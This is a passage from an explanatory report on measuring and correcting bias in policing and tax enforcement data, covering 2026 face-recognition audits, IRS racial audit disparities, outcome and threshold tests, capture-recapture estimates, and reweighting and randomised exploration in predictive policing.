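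### The British audits of 2026

Inspectors and regulators looked closely at police face searches in 2026. Published accounts of their work describe weak checks, poor records and photographs kept too long, but they give no count of the people in a gallery by ethnic group.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its report on retrospective facial recognition in November. According to the Home Office's *Summary* of the PND test, the ministry requested the inspection, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, because of the bias the laboratory found. The inspectors examined police forces and the National Crime Agency but did not cover live facial recognition.

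Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators treated matches as evidence and that some users uploaded unsuitable probes, including blurred images and images with several faces. The laboratory's accuracy figures come from mostly sharp photographs, so they don't apply to searches with such probes. Poor probes could also affect some groups more than others if the cameras in their areas are worse. An auditor could check this by recording each probe's image quality and the area it came from.

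The inspectors also found custody photographs that forces should have deleted. This was the closest any of the 2026 audits came to auditing the gallery's composition. A breakdown by group would show whether the unlawful photographs add to the skew or reduce it. The inspectors had access to the forces, so they were probably better placed than any outside researcher to get this breakdown.

It is less clear whether the police log their searches properly. CaraComp lists missing records among the inspectors' findings, but Bot Mutiny attributes the complaint to Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch. If searches go unlogged, nobody can calculate how often the same people come up or tell which custody records began with a match.

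*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) covers data protection audits of two police forces by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO audited Essex Police after the force had paused its live deployments. At Leicestershire Police, it examined retrospective searches because the force wasn't using live ones. The ICO found good practice and areas for improvement at both forces.

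By August the regulator had audited five forces and published its expectations for police use of facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* describes mixed compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better with the law in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches. The weaker compliance in retrospective searches is the greater concern for who is on file, because live watchlists are temporary and the gallery for retrospective searches keeps growing.

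Data protection audits mostly check whether a force has a lawful reason to hold and search each record, and whether it has good controls over who does so. A gallery can pass such an audit and still be badly skewed if officers arrested everyone in it lawfully but patrolled one group's streets far more. A balanced gallery can also fail, as in the earlier example where the balance came from unlawful records. An audit of legality therefore can't replace a count of how many people from each group are in the gallery, even when the same auditor could easily do both.

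The controls are less developed in Scotland. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found in 2025 that Police Scotland had no specific policy on retrospective image searches, although its staff knew of the Home Office's technical guidance.

The Home Office announced in November 2026 that it would create an independent watchdog to oversee police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. A permanent body could detect drift by repeating the same count of the PND every year, which a one-off inspection can't do.

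### The inspector general's report in New York

The inspector general for the New York Police Department (NYPD), who is part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on the force's face searches on 17 November 2026. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* summarises it. The NYPD largely complied with a 2020 city law that requires it to publish its surveillance policies, but the inspector general found gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping.

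The most widely reported gap is missing supervisor review. Under the NYPD's rules, a colleague must check a possible match and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to detectives. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, and about a third had no supervisor review. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) attributes the 26,000 searches to the Facial Identification Section and gives about 8,700 as a third of the Intelligence Division's total. Since 8,700 is also a third of 26,000, the two posts probably describe the same searches, with one naming the wrong unit. Neither post gives the number of wrong matches among the unreviewed searches, but the reviewed ones could help to estimate it. For example, if supervisors rejected 5 percent of the matches they saw, about 5 percent of the unreviewed matches should have failed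 too, unless staff skipped the review mainly in easy cases.

Investigators also broke department policy by using publicly available photographs of high-profile people as stand-ins for the person they were looking for. Such a search is almost certain to be non-mated, since the person in the photograph isn't the suspect. Any result shows who in the gallery looks most like the person in the photograph, so the make-up of the gallery influences who becomes a suspect even more than usual.

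The NYPD also searches more than one database. The department's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes comparing probes with arrest and parole photographs, but according to CaraComp, one unit also made nearly 100 approved requests for US Customs and Border Protection to search outside photograph collections. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, alleged in a letter that when the Facial Identification Section finds no match in the department's photographs, a unit of the Intelligence Division runs its own search and finds one. If so, an auditor who counted only the arrest and parole photographs would miss people whom only the second search can reach. A composition audit should therefore start with a list of every gallery that officers can search, including other agencies' galleries.

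In the same policy, the NYPD says it updated the section on disparate impacts in 2023 to reflect major improvements in the technology's accuracy, but those improvements don't affect who is in the gallery.

The Chief reports that the Legal Aid Society knows of seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. Police held one of those arrested, Trevis Williams, for two days in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident. He says he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. Seven is a minimum because it includes only the cases that reached one organisation. The police could produce a fuller count by linking each search to the outcome of its case.

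That would require better records than the inspector general has had. In an earlier review, the office could not audit the searches because agencies made requests in different ways and staff altered the submitted images before searching, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. An auditor needs the original and edited images, the full candidate list, and the name of whoever approved the match. The new report makes 17 recommendations. The office tracks how far the police have carried out its earlier recommendations in publications such as OIG-NYPD's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026), so New Yorkers should eventually learn which of the 17 the department adopts.

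## Finding out about people the system never checks

Because of selective labels, a system can look accurate while missing a whole group. Suppose a shop's watchlist leads guards to stop 100 people in a year, and 90 of them are carrying stolen goods. If another 500 thieves visited, all from a group with nobody on the watchlist, the shop's records would be the same.

A composition audit would show that the group is missing from the watchlist, but not how many of its members steal. To learn that, somebody has to check people the system wouldn't have picked, or infer the missing outcomes from the recorded ones.

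### Random audits of American taxpayers

Checking people at random is the most direct method, because the results describe everyone, including people nobody suspected. It is also expensive, and few agencies have the power to do it. One that does is the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. It audited about 780,000 (0.53 percent) of the 148 million returns for 2014, usually because a rule or a computer score suggested an error. It also audits a random sample of 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, checking them almost line by line.

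In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues combined 71,878 of these random audits with the records of ordinary audits to find out whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others, and why.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Because 12 percent of Americans are Black, the odds that a taxpayer is Black start at about 0.136 to 1. If the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black Americans as among others, the surname is 1.5 times as common, and Black Americans are three times as likely to live in the neighbourhood, the odds are multiplied by 2, 1.5 and 3. The result is 1.23 to 1, a probability of 55 percent. This calculation treats the three clues as independent among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true. But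 the probabilities came close to the races that 2.5 million of the taxpayers had reported on North Carolina's voter register.

Elzayn and colleagues then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts the taxpayer in the example as 0.55 of a Black taxpayer and 0.45 of a non-Black taxpayer. This mixes the two groups, so the estimated gap is too small. The second fits a straight line to the audit rates at different probabilities and reads off its values at 0 and 100 percent. This makes the estimated gap too large, because even among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher calculated probability more often, perhaps because they tend to be poorer. The North Carolina data confirmed the direction of both errors, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

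On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of other taxpayers. The estimates imply that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Results were similar for four other years between 2010 and 2018, and with other ways of inferring race.

### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more

Most of the gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to working people on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the estimated gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, though the true gap may be slightly larger.

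Black claimants might simply have underreported more tax. Ordinary audits can't settle this, because the IRS discovers errors only in the returns it audits. With random audits, researchers can calculate how often the IRS audits the members of a group who underreport by a given amount:

*share of the group's audited returns that underreport by that amount × the group's audit rate ÷ share of all the group's returns that underreport by that amount*

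If the IRS audits 3 percent of a group, and 10 percent of the group's audited returns underreport by more than $5,000, compared with 5 percent of all its returns, then the IRS audits 6 percent of the people who underreport by that much. The rate for all returns comes from the random audits. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every level of underreporting.

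They then tested whether the gap came from what the IRS was looking for. They treated the randomly audited claimants as if they were the whole population, ranked their returns by different rules, and selected the top 1.45 percent, which was the real audit rate for claimants. These are the lower estimates of the gap:

| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
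| The IRS's actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest actual underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

An algorithm designed to find the most unpaid tax would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The main IRS programme for these audits instead targeted wrongly claimed credits. Black claimants were more likely to list a child who didn't meet the legal tests (27 percent, against 16 percent of others), possibly in part because Black Americans are less likely to be married and an unmarried partner often can't claim the other partner's child.

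The IRS keeps its algorithm confidential, so the simulations only approximate it. But the rule based on predicted overclaims came close to the real audit rates, which is good evidence that the choice of target caused much of the gap. That choice also saved money. An audit cost the IRS about $370 if the claimant had substantial business income and $23 otherwise. Looking for all unpaid tax while auditing the same number of claimants would have raised costs about tenfold.

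The Dependent Database, the IRS's main tool for selecting these audits, may have added to the gap. It uses records of births and court decisions to check whether a child belongs on a return. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, describes gaps in such records in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). Fathers' Social Security numbers are often missing, more so for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers, and the IRS thinks this has probably raised the relative audit rate for Black taxpayers. Missing records can therefore bring honest fathers under suspicion, unlike gaps in a police gallery, which protect offenders from a search.

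### What the IRS did next

The study first appeared in January 2023. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel promised that the agency would not consider race when selecting returns for audit. The agency already did not consider race, and the racial gap had arisen anyway. In September the IRS (2023) told Congress that its own research with the Treasury had validated the study's general findings.

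The agency introduced a new scoring model and began developing two machine learning models to compete with the old selection method. One looks for false business expenses. According to an advisory subcommittee that wrote to the Treasury Department (2024), the IRS also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from each stream of returns and now picks the most productive cases as returns come in. The biggest change was a 53 percent drop in the number of EITC audits started by the division that handles most of them, from 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year to 86,521 in 2024.

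Cutting the number of audits can narrow the gap in audit rates without making the choice of whom to audit any fairer. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audits of claimants by 53 percent across the board, the rate would have fallen from 3.00 to about 1.41 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to about 0.49 percent for others. The gap would have roughly halved, but Black claimants would still have faced 2.9 times the rate of others. TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had no results yet from the new methods and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

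CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. The staff losses make it harder for the IRS to shift audits toward business income, where an audit costs sixteen times as much.

### Hit rates and how they mislead

Most enforcement agencies do no random audits, so researchers often look for bias in the ordinary records. A *hit-rate test*, or *outcome test*, compares how often checks succeed in each group. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea for lending. If the police search two groups of drivers and find drugs less often in one, officers are presumably searching that group on weaker grounds.

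Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how this can go wrong. Officers search every driver who has at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have a chance of either 1 or 75 percent, and Black drivers have a chance of either 1 or 50 percent. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drivers in each group have the higher chance:

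| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Searched | 100 | 100 |
| Found with contraband | 75 | 50 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 50% |
| Carrying but not searched | 9 | 9 |

The officers applied the same rule to everyone, but the hit rates suggest that they discriminate against Black drivers. A hit rate averages over everyone searched, including people far above the cutoff, whereas discrimination would mean using a lower cutoff for Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues call this problem *infra-marginality*.

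The error can also hide real discrimination. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the police searched 4 percent of the Black drivers they stopped and 2 percent of the white ones. They found contraband in 16 percent of searches of Black drivers and 13 percent of searches of white drivers, so a hit-rate test would suggest bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues concluded that bias against Black drivers was more likely.

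### Estimating the cutoff itself

They reached that conclusion with a *threshold test*, which estimates the lowest chance of finding contraband at which officers search people in each group. The model gives every stopped driver a chance of carrying contraband, drawn from a curve whose average and spread depend on the driver's race and the police department. It assumes that officers search anyone whose chance is above the cutoff for their group, and that they find contraband as often as those chances imply.

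Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the cutoff), but the records contain only two numbers for it, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that is 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues made the problem solvable by assuming that each curve combines one effect for race with one for the department, which leaves 606 unknowns. In effect, the test estimates the shape of a group's curve by comparing departments that search readily with departments that search rarely.

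They used 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014:

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |

Officers apparently searched Black drivers who had a 7 percent chance of carrying contraband, but not white drivers who had a 14 percent chance. Yet searches found contraband at similar rates, 29 percent for Black drivers and 32 percent for white drivers.

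The test's result depends on the form of its model. If officers search more readily at night and stop more Black drivers at that time, the test would find a lower cutoff for Black drivers even if officers treated everyone alike at any given hour. Jung and colleagues, in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), add that the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to run and understand, which discourages people from using it. They propose estimating each person's risk from detailed records, which few police forces have, and then comparing how officers treat people with equal risk.

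The test in Gaebler and Goel's *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (2025) needs only the search rate and hit rate for each group. It indicates discrimination if officers search one group more often and those searches find contraband less often. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive. Gaebler and Goel proved that a positive result is always right if, as the risk level rises, the share of people at that level who belong to one of the groups only rises or only falls.

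The Raleigh figures would be inconclusive under this test. The example of drivers with chances of 1, 50 and 75 percent breaks its assumption, because both groups include drivers at 1 percent, but only Black drivers are at 50 percent and only white drivers are at 75 percent. If 150 of every 1,000 Black drivers had the higher chance instead of 100, officers would search Black drivers more often than white drivers and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The test would then wrongly indicate discrimination.

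The assumption seems to hold better in real data. Gaebler and Goel found that it roughly held in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and that the test was nearly always right in simulations based on those data. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. It was positive for searches of Black people at 33 agencies and of Hispanic people at 32. An ordinary hit-rate test would have indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker grounds than Black people. Gaebler and Goel couldn't check the assumption directly on the Californian data, because officers there record many details only when they search someone.

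Every test in this family starts with people the police have already stopped. If officers stop one group on weaker grounds, the data are biased before any search takes place. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) shows how to calculate how much such earlier bias would matter, using police use of force as its example. The method varies the assumed bias in whom officers encounter and the assumed discrimination in whom they stop, neither of which the records contain. If there were no discrimination in stops, a bias factor of 1.06 in encounters, where 1 means no bias, would be enough to explain the measured racial gap in force. From about 1.33 upward, the data couldn't establish discrimination in force whatever one assumed about stops. Officers may still discriminate when they use force, but records that start with a stop can't prove it.

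### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Two officers who meet similar people but search different numbers of them provide information about the people in between. Suppose that a cautious officer and a keen one each stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by the cautious officer | 120 | 100 |
| Finds by the cautious officer | 36 | 30 |
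| Searches by the keen officer | 180 | 150 |
| Finds by the keen officer | 39 | 36 |
| Success rate of the keen officer's extra searches | 3 of 60 (5%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

The keen officer's hit rates are almost equal, at 22 percent for group A and 24 percent for group B. But the extra searches succeed less than half as often in group A, which suggests that the keen officer searches people in that group on weaker grounds. Hull, an economist at Brown University, calls such tests *marginal outcome tests* because they compare people about whom the decision-maker is undecided.

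Researchers can use the same idea to test an algorithm. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can directly compare an algorithm's choices with the judge's.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter judge releases 700 of another 1,000, of whom 56 miss their hearings. Researchers use the algorithm to remove the 200 riskiest people from the lenient judge's 900. If 40 of the remaining 700 missed their hearings, the algorithm did better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. Researchers can make this comparison because the court knows which of the 900 missed their hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used similar differences between judges to compare an algorithm with bail decisions in New York City.

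Both methods assume that the decision-makers face similar people. This is plausible if a rota assigns the cases, but doubtful if officers choose their own streets. The subtraction in the table also assumes that the keen officer would search everyone the cautious officer would, plus others. If the keen officer is a poor judge and picks different people, the 5 and 12 percent don't describe any real set of drivers.

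Outcomes are still missing where all the decision-makers agree, as with the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) suggests filling in these outcomes on the assumption that consistent experts are probably right. That may be reasonable when doctors all decline to test a healthy patient, but it could be a serious mistake with police. If no officer ever stops anyone in a wealthy suburb, the method would record everyone there as innocent.

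### Estimating a hidden population from overlapping lists

Overlapping lists can reveal how many people are on none of them. Ecologists count fish this way, and human rights researchers use the method to estimate how many people died in a war. Suppose that a town's arrest records name 200 drug dealers. A treatment charity that never shares names with the police has 150 dealers among its clients, and 30 people are on both lists. So the police have arrested 30 of the charity's 150 dealers, or 20 percent. If the charity's clients are typical, the police have arrested 20 percent of all the town's dealers, and there must be 1,000. As a formula,

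*size of the population = first list × second list ÷ number of people on both*

This would be useful for estimating coverage, whose denominator is the number of offenders. But the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other, which is rarely true of police lists. Suppose the second list is the police's own gang list, also with 150 dealers, and officers usually add people they have arrested. The overlap might then be 75 instead of 30, and the estimate would fall to 400. It would miss the other 600 dealers, and coverage by arrest records would seem to be 50 percent instead of 20.

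If officers copy names between lists only for group A, the error also distorts comparisons. If both groups have 1,000 dealers and equal coverage, group A would seem to have 400 dealers and group B 1,000, so group A's coverage would look two and a half times as high as group B's.

Even lists that officers keep separate can depend on each other, because some people are easier to catch. If each of 200 prolific dealers has a 60 percent chance of being on a given list, and each of 800 occasional dealers has a 10 percent chance, each list names 200 people and 80 are on both. The formula gives 500 dealers, half the true number. The estimate can also be too large if a clerk misses matches, for example by failing to notice that "Jon Smith" and "John Smyth" are the same man. Missing 10 of the 30 matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 1,000 to 1,500.

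Three or more lists help because the analyst can estimate how strongly the two lists in each pair depend on each other. Three lists sort people into seven visible combinations, such as being on the first and third but not the second. The eighth combination is the people on no list, and no amount of data on the other seven can determine their number without a further assumption. That assumption is hard to defend if all three lists come from the police, because the same patrols influence all of them.

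### What suits a face or DNA database

Random audits like the IRS's don't transfer directly to a police database. The IRS has a list of everyone who files a return and can require any of them to prove it is correct. The police have no list of offenders to sample from, and photographing random passers-by wouldn't show who had committed a burglary. Because a search of the database starts from a crime, the auditor needs a sample of crimes.

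Threshold tests and comparisons between decision-makers apply to the stage after a search, when an operator decides which candidates to pass on to detectives. If a force assigned searches to operators at random, it could compare operators who pass on many candidates with those who pass on few, and see how often the weakest accepted matches are right in each group. The comparison wouldn't reveal anything about an offender who isn't in the gallery.

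For those offenders, the best option is the method of overlapping lists, which here compares the gallery with a list of offenders whom police identified without searching it. Suppose an auditor takes 150 such solved crimes by members of group A and 150 by members of group B, and finds that 90 and 30 of the offenders were already enrolled. Coverage is then about 60 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, each within roughly 8 points. The auditor must use the gallery as it stood on the day of the crime, because police also added the offender's photograph when they made the arrest.

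The dependence problem comes back if detectives start with people they already know. Suppose they are twice as likely to identify an enrolled offender as an unenrolled one. True coverage of 60 and 20 percent would then appear to be 75 and 33 percent, and the ratio between the groups would fall from 3 to about 2.3. Using only cases in which a victim or witness named the offender would reduce the bias, though it would favour crimes between people who know each other. A force could also pick some of its failed searches at random and investigate those crimes more thoroughly. This would come closest to a random audit, although it would reach only crimes that detectives can solve by other means.

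DNA databases allow one more check because police keep profiles from unsolved crimes. If someone's first sample matches one of these profiles, the database was missing that offender when the crime took place. Counting these matches by group and year would show whom the database had been missing, but only among people the police eventually enrolled.

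## Correcting the data a system learns from

A police force that knows how likely it was to collect each record can adjust for that before using the records to decide where to patrol next. Ensign and colleagues developed such an adjustment for their urn model, in which police visit the area with more records more often and so collect still more records there.

### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

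Suppose an officer spends 90 of 100 days in area A and 10 in area B, and finds a crime on one day in five in either area. The officer records 18 crimes in A and 2 in B, although the areas are identical. The correction is to randomly drop 90 percent of the incidents discovered in A and 10 percent of those discovered in B, which leaves an average of 1.8 records from each area.

To see why this works, let *p* be the share of patrols that goes to A, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B. The average number of records that survive per day is

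*p* × *a* × (1 − *p*) for area A, and (1 − *p*) × *b* × *p* for area B.

The rates at which the two areas add surviving records both contain *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the officer patrols a given one of them. The surviving records therefore come in at the ratio of the areas' crime rates, *a* to *b*, wherever the officer goes. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the second area's share of patrols settles at 52.4 percent instead of 100 percent.

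The rule wastes data, discarding about 16 of the 20 records in the example. In this form, it also works only for two areas. If three equally criminal areas get 60, 30 and 10 percent of patrols, dropping those percentages of their records leaves them in the ratio 24 to 21 to 9. To make them equal, the force would have to keep a sixth of the first area's records, a third of the second's and all of the third's. Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to extend to more areas but foresee technical difficulties with the much smaller probabilities.

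### The same correction as a survey weight

In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson solved a similar problem in survey statistics by showing how to use a sample in which some people were more likely to be chosen than others. If a pollster interviews one in 100 city residents and one in 10 villagers, each city interview counts for 100 people and each village interview for 10. In the patrol example, a record from A counts for 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, and a record from B for 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. A's 18 records and B's 2 records then each count for 20, the number of crimes the officer would have found by spending all 100 days in either area. Ensign and colleagues describe their discard rule as a variant of this method that drops records instead of weighting them.

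Weighting keeps every record but can't add information. If a daily lottery decides where the officer goes, the estimate for A is typically off by about 4 crimes and the estimate for B by about 14. The officer has a 13 percent chance of finding nothing in B, in which case the estimate for B is zero.

### Results in the urn and in PredPol

Ensign and colleagues tested the rule with the estimated drug incidents in Oakland. They compared the area with the most records, which had 609 past incidents, first with the area that had the second most and then with a randomly chosen area that had 7. If patrols were proportional to drug use, the area with the most records would get 56.7 percent of them in the first comparison and 61.0 percent in the second. The uncorrected urn model sent it nearly all patrols in both comparisons. The corrected model moved to about the proportional shares, even when it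 started with 99 percent of the records in one area.

The correction doesn't require access to the forecasting software, because the force filters the records before the software trains on them. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's published model, the corrected predictions centred on the right split. They were still quite noisy, and a real force goes through each year only once.

Reported incidents need different treatment, because residents phone them in regardless of where the officer is. If each area had 100 burglary reports and the force applied the 90/10 discard to them, it would keep 10 from A and 90 from B, and B would look nine times as dangerous as A. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard only discovered incidents. They also count reports from the area without the officer at full weight, to make up for the discoveries nobody made there. The extra weight may be unnecessary in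 their model, because reports already arrive in the right proportions and discovered incidents do so after the discard, so any fixed mix of the two should also have the right proportions.

### What breaks the correction

The rule adjusts for where officers were, but not for what they did there. If officers stop three times as many people per shift in A, they will find about three times as many drug offences per shift, and the corrected records will make A look three times as criminal. In the phone-tracking study, officers also made more arrests per hour in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and weighting by patrol time would not remove that difference.

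Unequal reporting causes the same problem, because the discard rule leaves reports as they are. A police force could divide reports by the reporting rates if a victim survey had measured them, but those rates change. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research in which people's willingness to report depended more on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate than on whether they thought the police effective. Past experiences as a victim and past dealings with officers also affect reporting. A correction based on a survey taken before a police scandal may be badly wrong after it.

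Weighting by the wrong visit probabilities can reverse the error. Suppose a force assumes the 90/10 split, but officers answering emergency calls actually spent 30 of the 100 days in B. They would find 14 crimes in A and 6 in B, and dividing by the assumed probabilities would give 15.6 and 60. B would appear to have almost four times as much crime as A, although the two areas are identical. To correct the probabilities, the force would need location data from radios or cars, not just the patrol plan.

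Weighting cannot correct for an area that officers never visit, because there are no records to weight. Ensign and colleagues avoid this problem because their simulated officer has some chance of visiting each area every day. A force that always patrols the twenty highest-ranked squares never visits the others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a similar condition for decisions about people. Exact estimates are possible if every kind of case has some chance of being checked and the choice of which cases to check depends only on recorded information. Without those assumptions, the data support only a range of estimates.

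Patrols may also prevent crimes, and *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) points out that a crime somebody planned but didn't commit never enters the data. If constant patrols halve crime in an area, the corrected records will show the halved rate, the force will move officers away, and crime may return.

### Sending some checks at random

*Exploration* is the usual remedy for places with no data. An agency makes most of its checks where it expects to find something and assigns the rest at random, to keep learning. In a city of 200 squares, a force with 100 patrols a day could send 90 where the forecast points and choose squares at random for the other 10. Each square would then get a random visit about once every 20 days. The force would know the probability of each random visit and could use it to weight the data.

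Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose a smoother version for insurance claims. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and never look at the lowest-ranked ones. The proposed strategy instead selects claims at random, weighted by their predicted chance of fraud, so a claim at 30 percent is six times as likely to be investigated as one at 5 percent. In simulations, models trained on claims selected the usual way could fail to learn which features go with fraud, while those trained on claims selected by the randomised strategy appeared to learn them correctly. Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, when such a strategy is guaranteed to work.

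Random visits don't fully correct the data, because officers may miss some crimes. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in a model where each officer can catch at most one offender. If ten officers catch seven offenders, the force knows there were seven crimes, but if they catch ten, it knows only that there were at least ten. An allocation of officers is fair in this model if offenders in every district have about the same chance of being caught.

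They proved that no method can guarantee near-perfect fairness for every possible pattern of crime unless it sends officers numbering half the residents to each district in turn, for many days, which no police force could do. The proof uses two patterns that are the same on ordinary days and differ only on rare ones, when one produces far more crime. A force that never sends enough officers can't tell which pattern it faces.

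A police force can use ordinary days to estimate how common extreme ones are if it assumes that daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent events. It can then allocate officers each day using its best current estimate, unless that would leave a district without officers. In that case, it repeats the previous day's allocation so that it keeps collecting data from every district.

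The researchers tried this on reported crimes from 21 Philadelphia districts, with 500 simulated officers and about 564 crimes a day. The allocation settled near the best fair one well before the 2,000-round simulation ended. The method underestimated crime in every district, but by similar proportions, so the split of officers between districts was still about right. With 400 officers, limiting the difference between districts in the chance of being caught to 4 points did not reduce the number of catches.

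This result depends heavily on the assumption that officers always find an offender when there is one. In a second model, officers stop people at random, and an offender's chance of being caught is the number of officers divided by the number of residents. A fair force would then allocate officers by population and ignore crime rates. Real officers fall somewhere between these two models, and the right allocation depends on where they fall.

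### What exploration costs in tax audits

The best measurements of the cost come from IRS data. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) compared methods of choosing 600 returns a year from the agency's 2006–2014 random audits, in which the underpayment on every return was known. Each method had to find unpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment among all taxpayers.

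Their own method sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, draws more often from the riskier groups, and picks at random within a group. The chance of selecting each return is known, so Horvitz and Thompson's weights apply. The table compares it with always choosing the highest predictions, with doing that but making some choices at random, and with choosing everyone at random:

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Typical scatter of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
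|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted groups | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The unbiased method lost about 5 percent of the revenue, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while auditing entirely at random lost 71 percent. In this case, then, a little exploration cost little revenue.

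The third and fourth columns make the choice harder. The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single one is typically about 31 percent off, a larger error than that of the biased estimate from the highest predictions. The weighted estimate's errors fall on both sides of the true value, so they would cancel over many estimates, while the bias would remain. An agency that needs one good estimate this year might reasonably prefer the biased one in the second row. Henderson and colleagues argue that many public agencies can't accept an estimate without a guarantee against bias. A different setting of their method reduced the scatter to 24.5 percent for another $1 million.

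Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions found the most money, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that errors in the model and changes in the tax returns caused enough accidental exploration, and warn that this may not hold in a larger population. These results all come from replays of past audits, not a live trial.

### Who bears the random checks

Random checks often fall on people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, calls such taxpayers "guinea pigs" who spend time and money on an audit so that the agency can improve. Witnesses made similar complaints to Congress in 1995, and one proposal was to compensate these taxpayers. The government may also lose revenue. Lederman (2020) told Congress that in studies of audited individuals, those whom the IRS found to owe nothing generally paid less tax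 in later years, though the results weren't always statistically significant. She suggests that some of them feel safe from another audit, especially if audits aren't random.

Random searches by police also face a legal objection, because most American jurists think a search is reasonable only if officers suspect the particular person. Harcourt and Meares (2011), in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, reply that most suspicion in modern policing attaches to groups, so targeted searches already burden people for resembling somebody else. They propose making the random search the model of a reasonable one. Harcourt (2010) argues that the current approach makes targeted communities bear all the burdens of policing, while random checkpoints would spread them. Benin (2013), in *Randomizing Immigration Enforcement*, considers the proposal for immigration stops.

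Both sides can be right about the same numbers. In an invented town, group A has 20,000 people and group B has 80,000. The police make 1,000 stops, and 30 percent of targeted stops and 5 percent of random ones find something. Targeted stops go to group A 80 percent of the time:

| | All targeted | All random | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders found | 300 | 50 | 275 |
| Innocent people stopped, group A | 560 | 190 | 523 |
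| Innocent people stopped, group B | 140 | 760 | 202 |
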